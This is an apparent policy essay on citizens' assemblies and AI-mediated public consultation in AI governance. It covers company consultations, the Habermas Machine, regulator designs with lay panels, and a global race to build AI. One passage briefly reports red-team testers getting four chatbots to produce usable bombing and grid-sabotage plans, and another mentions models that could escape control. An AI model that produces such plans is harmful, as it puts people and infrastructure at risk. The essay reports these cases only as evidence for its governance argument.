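For *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) surveyed 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries about letting randomly chosen citizens decide instead of politicians. Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political ability and hostile feelings towards elites. It also depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to choose the policy they wanted, so some might stop supporting assemblies after a few decisions they disliked.

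Paulis, Vittori and colleagues (2026), in *A foot in the door?*, surveyed the members of an assembly in Luxembourg and 1,797 other residents before and after the assembly debated climate policy in 2022. Members became more supportive of holding more assemblies. Residents who had only heard of the assembly were slightly more willing to join one than residents who hadn't, but no more likely to support giving randomly chosen citizens the final decision. Members supported that idea less than residents who had only heard of the assembly, by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 68 members answered the second survey, and people in Luxembourg trust their politicians more than most Europeans do. Still, the result is awkward for Guerrero, because the people with direct experience of an assembly were the least supportive of letting one make the law.

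## Can consultation through AI companies and their models do the same work?

A citizens' assembly rarely has more than a few hundred members, whereas ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. AI companies could therefore ask far more people what they want and use AI to sort the answers. They have already run several consultations.

| Consultation | Who took part | What they did | What followed |
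|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built ways to consult the public | Prototypes |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | Over 1,500 people in four countries | Deliberated online about chatbots | Input to Meta's policy staff |
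| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked sample answers | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta and five other companies, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Deliberated online about AI agents | A published report |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Talked to an AI interviewer | A published report and a further study |

In none of them could the public have made a company do something it didn't want to do.

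### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for judging answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write a different one. The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

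Participants used Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and anything offensive or off topic, which left 275 statements. Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates.

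Suppose the larger group has 80% of the voters. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, roughly the score for 85% support in each group. The rule protects the smaller group, but it also excludes almost every question on which people seriously disagree.

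About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

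Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) points out that a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and Claude, wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026.

Participants could also influence only how a chatbot talks, not what Anthropic connects it to, let alone whether Anthropic should train a more powerful one. For example, researchers removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, for the sound technical reason that a constitution can't give a model the means to do so. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that the 2026 constitution puts Anthropic's authority above everyone else's, and that such a thorough document can make open political questions look settled.

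### Advice that companies could refuse

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers consulted people about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had chosen, but didn't comment on the Spec itself. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

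Researchers, and in some cases a model, turned these disagreements into proposals for OpenAI's internal reviewers. The reviewers accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase, a news site, the remaining disagreements were about content boundaries and political engagement. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution here, because someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them, each tailored to its reader. But OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-level rules, and it never asked participants whether the final changes were what they had meant.

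Meta's forums are closer to an assembly, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them much like its deliberative polls. Software moderates the small groups and helps them write questions for the experts, according to the lab's 2026 report on a forum where 319 Americans discussed AI wearables. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the results "complement" what the company hears from experts and others.

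Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, which also involved Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question is close to market research. Neither question covered whether companies should release agents at all, so a participant who opposed release would have had to raise the issue unprompted.

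Participants at the 2023 forum discussed romantic relationships with chatbots. According to an observer from Democracy Technologies, one participant accepted them if users know they are talking to AI, and another called the idea creepy. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters obtained a leaked copy of the rules and asked about it. Forum members had no right to inspect such rules.

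From 2009, Facebook (now Meta) let users vote on its site rules, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 the company proposed abolishing these votes. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal the next month, and 88% opposed it, but the threshold was roughly 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. Meta has since given up some control by agreeing to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it doesn't have to follow the board's advice on policy.

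### How the Habermas Machine works

Polis can show where people agree, but it doesn't help them write a common position. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a Google DeepMind system that does. The system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Members of a small group, usually five people, communicate only through the system.

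1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that members will see. Members rank those themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
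5. Members criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write and select a revised statement.

The voting rule compares drafts in pairs. Suppose a group is discussing licences for frontier AI, and the drafts propose licensing every model (A), only the largest (B) or none (C).

| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C |
| One | B, A, C |
| Two | C, B, A |

B beats both A and C by three members to two, so it wins even though only one member ranks it first. If the second model wrongly predicted that member's ranking as A, B, C, then A would beat both of the others by three to two. If the system showed the group only the winner, that one error would change the group's statement. Letting members rank several drafts themselves reduces this risk, but they can still choose only among the drafts they are shown.

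### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result doesn't show that the system can beat a professional. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

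Deliberation through the system also brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. That gap grew by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change among people who only read one another's opinions. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so people may have been responding to mediation in general more than to the AI in particular.

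The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. But members covered nine questions in three one-hour sessions and heard no experts, whereas Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion alone.

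Some critics think the system is wrong to aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never said discussion should do so. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it does so fairly. Such a statement would help a regulator understand why people disagree, but the regulator would still have to decide whether a company may release a model.

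### From five people to a thousand

A modern language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but a person can't easily check its summary of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the summary could be bland or include opinions nobody expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, then combine the ten clusters. People could check the statements at each stage.

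This would make errors easier to find, but it could lose the views of small minorities. If 10% of the public held a view and chance spread them evenly, each table of ten would have one such person. If a table's statement left out that person's view, the view would not reach the next stage from that table. If most tables did this, the final statement would suggest that hardly anyone held the view. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with 1,000 people.

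Even if consultation through AI models could do the same work, members who never meet would be less likely to build trust in or sympathy for one another, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Some may, however, be more honest when nobody else knows what they wrote.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would prefer to start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible and end with a global assembly. In her August 2026 essay, she argues that there may not be time for this and proposes starting with the fastest method, then adding slower ones.

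The first tier would be a mass consultation through the companies' chatbots. People would say what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stayed visible.

In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online in real time, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The third would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and then a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that companies don't own the result.

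The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She also suggests that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. That would give the text some force, but only if the people who control the chips agreed to withhold them.

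Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users may not represent humanity, the models have their own biases, and outsiders might not be able to see how millions of answers became one text. She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. The comparison is partly fair, but women often had to fight for decades for those corrections, and an AI constitution written in months might shape technology that is hard to change later.

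She is less convincing when she tells Anthropic's chief executive that his researchers have already proved the first tier can work. In the 2023 project, about 1,000 people voted on short statements, and researchers selected and merged the statements by hand. The project didn't test whether models could fairly summarise hundreds of millions of conversations.

### Users are not the public

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is the nearest thing to a trial of Landemore's first tier. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages, more than any team of human interviewers could have done in that time. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted the follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews by what people hoped for and feared.

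The interviews still reached regions unevenly. About 23,000 interviewees (29%) were in North America and about 2,000 (2.5%) in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. Anthropic also notes that the interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worthwhile, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns.

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it and 64% of all Americans. A poll of a million daily users would have a sampling error of only about 0.1 percentage points, but if they answered like those in the survey, it would still underestimate the national figure by ten points.

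Users and non-users have similar views on some questions. Among people who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of people overall. But these heavy users were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, and whether to do so is one of the main questions a global consultation would have to ask.

Using AI to run a consultation about AI may put off more people, particularly sceptics, whose views it needs to include. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

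### What gets lost in a summary

In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which warn about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A model might file those 200 under "community impact" or leave them out. The summary would still cover 98% of the comments, so a simple accuracy score would barely drop. Weinberg adds that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and favour the way speakers of the majority language frame an issue.

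This is consistent with the finding that the Habermas Machine gave minorities extra weight. One dissenter in a group of five makes up 20% of the group and can criticise the draft directly, while the 200 commenters make up 2% of their group and may never see how the model classified them.

A model's own values could also affect the summary. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the values of 25 frontier models with those of people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average person, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. They also tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. A model can describe a view it doesn't share, so these findings don't prove that its summaries would be biased, but they are a good reason to test the summaries before relying on them.

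### Simulated citizens

AI mediators save time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf.

Such representatives can be accurate. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Models do worse without interviews. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that when ChatGPT imitated survey respondents, its average opinions were realistic but varied less than real people's, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

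It is also easier to predict what people think now than what they would think after hearing evidence. Some opinions shifted sharply over the weekend of America in One Room, and an interview the week before might not have been enough to predict those shifts.

Even a perfect prediction would not give the public any power. Real participants can walk out, tell a journalist that the briefing was biased, or vote against a government that ignores them. A company could rerun a simulation until it got the answer it wanted, with no participants who could object. A much safer use of simulations would be to help organisers test a question before they put it to real people.

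### Several models, open records and independent hosts

Organisers could have models from several companies summarise the same answers and then compare the results. If each of three models had a 30% chance of missing a rare view, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. But if they had learned from similar data and tended to miss the same views, all three could miss it close to 30% of the time. Landemore adds that a few companies would still control all the models.

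Open records would help outsiders find such mistakes. Huang and colleagues published their participants' statements and votes, so anyone can recalculate the scores or try a different cut-off. Interviews are harder to publish because they contain personal details. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their answers and letting them report errors. Weinberg would also bar any tool from public use if independent tests showed that it protected minority views less well than human summarisers.

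An outside organization could choose the consultation question and publish the answer even if the company disliked it. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own international consultations, the Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings. But independence is hard to maintain in such a small field. Saffron Huang, who co-led the 2023 constitution project for the Collective Intelligence Project, later led the 81,000 interviews at Anthropic.

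A company with a stake in the answer can still publish bad news. Anthropic published its finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. But Anthropic could publish that result and still keep the decisions for itself. Any company could do the same, even if its consultation had an independent host and a perfect summary.

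## How could a citizens' assembly be built into an AI regulator?

A law could give a citizens' panel a say in choosing its question and a right to an answer. DemocracyNext lists the lack of both among the main limits of the forums that AI companies run. Assemblies have also asked for new regulators, though asking for one doesn't give citizens a part in running it. Canadian assemblies recommended a Digital Services Regulator, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. EPFL reports that the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals included a federal AI office.

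### Six designs, from advice to a veto

| Design | What the panel can do | What the regulator must do | Closest working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with a duty to reply | Recommend | Answer in public by a deadline | Brussels parliament's mixed committees |
| Standing council | Choose topics and call assemblies | Answer on topics it didn't pick | East Belgium |
| Limits set in advance | Say how much risk is acceptable before a model exists | Apply the limit or defend another | Citizens Council of Britain's NICE |
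| Review afterwards | Judge whether past decisions followed the rules | Answer each finding | California's civil grand juries |
| Votes on the board | Help decide each licence | Share its power | Japan's lay judges |
| Veto | Stop a release | Wait, or ask parliament to overrule the panel | None at a national regulator |

A duty to reply places little burden on a regulator, and its value depends on what counts as a reply. In 2021 the Brussels regional parliament brought together 45 residents chosen by lottery and 15 of its members to discuss 5G mobile networks. The residents' votes were advisory, but members who rejected a proposal that most residents supported had to explain why. California has stricter rules for replies to civil grand juries, which are groups of residents who investigate local government for a year. An agency must say that it has carried out a recommendation, will do so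 by a stated date, needs up to six months to study it, or won't do it and why. If the French government had been required to give one of those answers for each of the climate convention's 149 measures, it would have been harder to count a weakened measure as a success.

Officials can also write proposals with the panel. Members of Paris's permanent citizens' assembly worked with the city on a bill about homelessness, which the city council passed in July 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, draws lessons from this work in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy series. Joint drafting leaves less room to weaken a proposal later, but it gives officials influence over the text from the start.

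NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, offers a useful precedent for panels that set limits in advance. From 2002, a Citizens Council of 30 people, recruited to resemble the public, advised it on the value judgements behind those decisions. Most members once said that NICE should sometimes pay extra to save an identifiable person from imminent death. NICE disagreed and published its reasons. The council couldn't force NICE to change its mind, but anyone could see what the public's panel and the experts disagreed about.

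A panel that reviews past decisions would check whether the regulator followed its own rules. It could work from completed files rather than during an emergency, so it would need less speed and less technical skill. California's civil grand juries review local government in this way every year, though many of their members are volunteers screened by judges, and retired people tend to be over-represented. A review can't undo the release of an open-weight model, but it can show that the regulator waived its limit for one company and not for another.

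People chosen by lottery can share decisions with professionals, as they do in Japan's trials for serious crimes. Six randomly chosen citizens and three judges decide guilt and sentence together, and a majority must include at least one judge. Suppose an AI Licensing Commission gave three of its nine seats to people chosen by lottery and the other six to experts. If the three voted together, they would decide the outcome unless at least five of the six experts voted the same way.

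Three people are a very poor sample of the public, though. If 60% of the public opposed releasing a model, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen members would support it is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

The chance that most of a random panel of 150 would support it is about 0.5%. Six lay judges can be enough because they decide what happened in one case, whereas commissioners would also have to represent the public's tolerance of risk. A safer design would have a large panel set the risk limit and one or two of its members sit on the board to watch how the experts apply it.

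A veto would give the most power to people whom voters can't remove. A milder version would let a two-thirds majority of the panel stop a release for 90 days, during which parliament could overrule the panel. But Google alone released two leading models within about three weeks in autumn 2026, and a panel that had to study every release would become a second regulator with less time. In the United States, seats with binding votes would also be subject to the constitutional rule on who appoints federal officers. A department head could formally appoint the people the lottery picked, but might refuse.

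### East Belgium's standing council

Most assemblies end when they report, so nobody from the assembly is left to press for an answer. East Belgium, Belgium's German-speaking community of about 80,000 people, tried to solve this in 2019. Its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lottery from former assembly members. Council members serve 18 months, and a third leave every six months.

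The council picks the subject for each citizens' assembly, which has 25 to 50 members, and decides how long it will meet. Politicians can suggest subjects, and so can any resident who collects 100 signatures. Each assembly ends by presenting its recommendations at a public meeting with the responsible parliamentary committee and minister. At a second meeting, the politicians say what they will do and give reasons for anything they reject. Everyone meets again within about a year to check progress.

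The early assemblies dealt with nursing care, inclusive schooling and affordable housing, which the regional parliament largely controls, so it couldn't pass the blame. East Belgium's record is good evidence that a council of ordinary people can manage an agenda for years and keep bringing politicians back to answer to it. It is weaker evidence of influence, because a government can accept recommendations to do what it already planned. It is also easier to hold a parliament of 25 members to its word, in a place where many people know their representative, than a national agency dealing with Google.

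For an AI regulator, citizens' power to set the agenda may matter more than any right to a reply. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI was never officially asked whether companies should build more powerful systems at all. A standing citizens' council could have put that question to the panel.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should instead study lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. The objection applies less to a standing council than to a one-off assembly, but even East Belgium's standing council cannot call a strike or withhold votes. A regulator that ignored the council would have more to fear if unions and patients' groups took up the council's complaint.

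### One decision, step by step

Suppose a country has a nine-member AI Licensing Commission and a standing citizens' council like East Belgium's, and it wants to set a limit on the risk from frontier models.

The council would write the question after hearing objections from developers and their critics. The question might be how high a yearly risk the country should accept, from all licensed models together, of an AI-related disaster that kills at least 50 people. Members could add a question of their own, such as whether to license models above a certain capability. Organisers would then send about 20,000 invitations, which would yield 400 to 1,000 volunteers at the usual response rates. They would draw 150 of these volunteers, using a quota for attitudes to AI.

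The witnesses should include a developer's safety staff, independent evaluators, an emergency planner, a patients' group hoping for new medicines and a researcher who wants development to stop. After the second weekend, members would choose the remaining witnesses. Members would probably also ask a chatbot about the subject at home, so a company with a stake in the result would be briefing them in private. Organisers can't prevent this, but they could show members how several companies' models answer the same question.

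Assembly members need to know the estimated risk, who produced each estimate and how often such tests have been wrong, but not how testers got a model to help with a weapon. Twelve of them, chosen by a second lottery, could read the confidential results in a secure room and tell the others only whether the public summary was fair.

On the fourth weekend, staff should show members how each proposed limit would affect AI models already in use. A limit that sounds reasonable might ban a product that half the members use at work, and they should know that before they vote.

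Suppose the final votes are as follows.

| Highest acceptable chance per year | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 |

The strictest limit has the most supporters, but 90 of the 150 members want something looser. If everyone prefers the option nearest to their own, the middle limit beats the strictest by 90 to 60 and the loosest by 110 to 40. It is also the median, the middle choice when all 150 are ordered from loosest to strictest. If the assembly votes by median, a few members can't move the result far by naming an extreme number.

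The commission would have 60 days to adopt the limit, or to set a different one and defend it before parliament. It would then divide the total risk among the models it expected to license. If it expected 20 models with equal and independent risks, each could carry a risk of about one in 200,000. The commission would refuse a licence for a model with an estimated risk of one in 50,000, even though that is a fifth of the national limit. It could give a larger share to a model with large medical benefits, but it would have to reduce the shares of other models. The commission would publish the estimate beside the limit in each licence decision, and a review panel would check a sample of decisions every year.

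| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Framing the question, choosing witnesses, recruiting members | 10 weeks |
| Five weekends of hearings, discussion and voting | 14 weeks |
| The commission's reply | Up to 60 days |

The whole process would take about eight months. The French climate convention took nine months to reach its recommendations, and Snohomish County's assembly on AI approved 35 of more than 50 proposals in three weekends. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the county assembly's membership at 40, while Mehr Demokratie puts it at 29. If 29 is the number who stayed to the end, a national panel should recruit plenty of substitutes.

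Costs vary even more than durations. Climate Assembly UK brought 108 people together for six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. France's convention cost €6.7 million, or nearly €45,000 per member. At those rates, a panel of 150 could cost between about £720,000 and €6.7 million. The higher figure is roughly what OpenAI plans to spend on computing every hour and a half, on average, in 2026.

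### Can an assembly keep up with AI?

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, concedes that they are slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. Kornbluh, a critic of the administration's light-touch approach to AI, wants quicker public control for the same reason. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. A panel that spent eight months studying one model would report on a product its developer had already replaced.

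A limit on risk lasts longer than a rule about a particular model because it describes the harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a limit in 2001 that engineers can still apply to equipment designed since. People's views on how many deaths are tolerable may change, but probably less often than every three months.

In an emergency, such as a model breaking into hospital computers, the regulator has to act before any panel could meet. A panel could decide in advance what officials may do, for instance suspend a model for 14 days but not seize the company, and a review panel could later check whether they stayed within those limits. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels can match the pace of technology because organisers can reconvene them quickly. Reconvened members would need less teaching, but as they served longer and learned more about AI, they would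 become less like the rest of the public.

Taiwan offers some evidence that a consultation can be quick. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, brought about 450 randomly recruited people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. Parliament passed a law against online fraud in July. A law on frontier models would take longer, because fraud was a familiar problem and few voters would defend the fraudsters. Tang, who began the programme and so is not an independent source, has since said in a conversation on the speech archive SayIt that the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk and draws on the people each kind of system has harmed.

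DemocracyNext suggests that delay may be useful, since deliberation could slow things down "just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions. But the panel's deliberation delays a release only if the regulator can hold it until the panel reports.

### Secret evidence, lobbying and members nobody elected

A citizens' panel on AI could handle secret evidence with methods that courts have long used. Under a 1980 American law, a judge in a spy trial can approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, and jurors who do see classified evidence don't need a security clearance. Panel members often need only the conclusion. Kornbluh describes a test in which government investigators posed as attackers, and within half a day four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the electricity grid. A panel could weigh that result without seeing the plans.

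In a trial, a judge oversees both sides, and each side's lawyers can challenge a misleading summary of the evidence. An AI panel would need someone who can make such challenges, such as a security-cleared advocate whose job is to argue that the regulator has hidden too much. Without one, the panel's members would have to trust the regulator they are meant to check.

Companies would certainly try to influence the panel. A majority of 150 people is harder to bribe than five of nine commissioners, and organisers can keep members' names private until they have voted. Random selection also removes campaign donors. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* goes too far in concluding that it "shields against capture", because lobbyists would turn to the people who write the briefing and pick the witnesses. A standing council of 24 who serve for 18 months would also be an easier target than an assembly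 that meets for five weekends. The law could require members to record every contact and to take no money or job from an AI company for, say, two years afterwards. It would also have to guarantee them proper pay, because a software engineer would lose more from a ban on future jobs than a retired teacher would.

These precautions don't let voters remove anyone. That seems acceptable when a panel gives advice, conducts reviews, or sets limits that the commission can reject, because an official accountable to the public through elections still makes the final decision. It is a serious objection to a binding veto, where Lafont's complaint about blind deference applies in full. A country that wanted to give a panel a veto could require parliament to renew the panel's mandate every few years, so that voters could at least hold parliament responsible for it.

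### A witness for the AI race

National panels can't slow a race between countries. Landemore and Tang addressed this problem in their September 2026 essay on the pace of frontier AI. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for easing the pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed. The essay argues that the chief executives still can't just stop, because American companies race one another inside a larger race between Washington and Beijing. Each company can say that slowing down would let China win.

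Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country gets by racing on.

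The table gives invented payoffs to company A.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 3 |

If A believes that its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so A should slow down if *p* is above three-quarters. If there are five rivals who must all slow down, and they choose independently, A needs to be about 94.4% sure of each one, because 0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75. Declarations of support from chief executives are unlikely by themselves to make A that confident.

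Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance instead of a world government. This requires inspectors who can check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang think evaluators such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI could do the inspections. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to accept their word. The witness would be a global citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of companies and states.

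The argument depends on the payoffs. Suppose a company that raced while its rivals slowed down would gain 5, unless its model caused a disaster that left it with nothing. If the chance of disaster is *r*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *r*), which is more than the 4 it would get by slowing down too whenever *r* is below 20%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a company that feels sure its rivals will slow down has even more reason to race. Landemore and Tang say that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, and a leader who shares their view of the danger would agree. Trump, who dismisses such warnings, presumably wouldn't. A trusted witness would help with such a leader only by changing his estimate of the danger.

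Rivals have also verified agreements without a neutral inspector. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and each side trusted its own people. But inspectors can't decide how slow AI development should be. A global assembly would have a better claim to decide that than the companies or the two governments.

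The assembly would still have no state behind it. It couldn't fine an American company, and its inspectors could enter data centres in China or the United States only if those governments let them in. Beijing might accept an assembly only if it could screen the Chinese members, and Washington would then have no reason to trust them. Tang's position as Taiwan's cyber ambassador is unlikely to make the plan more welcome in Beijing. The assembly could begin with willing countries, as Landemore suggests for a global constitution, but it wouldn't achieve its aim if either China or the United States stayed out.

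Tang favors something narrower than a general slowdown. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang told Japanese television that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that they should receive the computing power meant for poorly understood systems, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). An assembly following that advice would have to decide which uses are safe, but the same frontier model is often used for translation and also does things that nobody understands.

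### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a more modest campaign to give citizens a role in an existing forum. It asks the UN to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Its supporters include groups in India, Uganda and Latin America, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat.

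The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and followed it with recommendations for the next Dialogue, due in New York in 2027. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation asks what the UN should do with the Dialogue. That question is also a difficulty for the campaign, because the Dialogue makes no binding decisions that citizens could influence.

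Efforts to build citizens' assemblies into AI regulation have moved slowly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. It began with climate change and planned to turn to AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson, who both help run the assembly, list four next steps, including "institutional docking", which means a fixed connection to a body with power.

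A cheaper option would be to use assemblies that already exist. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) proposes an expert group with a budget to commission deliberation from them, for example by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's effect on the environment. An AI regulator could do this without waiting for a law. The assembly members would already know how to deliberate, and they would answer questions about the parts of AI that overlap with their own subject.

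### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more public participation is the right aim. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) makes five objections. Decisions about AI don't generally need the kind of public authorisation that government needs. Participation duplicates work that legislatures, agencies and courts already do. It takes time and money, and distributes those burdens unfairly. Participants can overlook moral problems. And participation doesn't repair the injustices that make people call for it, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing.

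The first objection is persuasive when a company is choosing its chatbot's tone, but much less so when a state is licensing the release of a dangerous model, because the state is then deciding which risks to impose on people who never agreed to them. The second depends on how well existing institutions work, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Paying members and drawing them by lottery would ease the third, the burden on people with little spare time, though it wouldn't remove it. The fourth fits the evidence well, since none of the assemblies on AI produced detailed recommendations about models that help make weapons or escape control.

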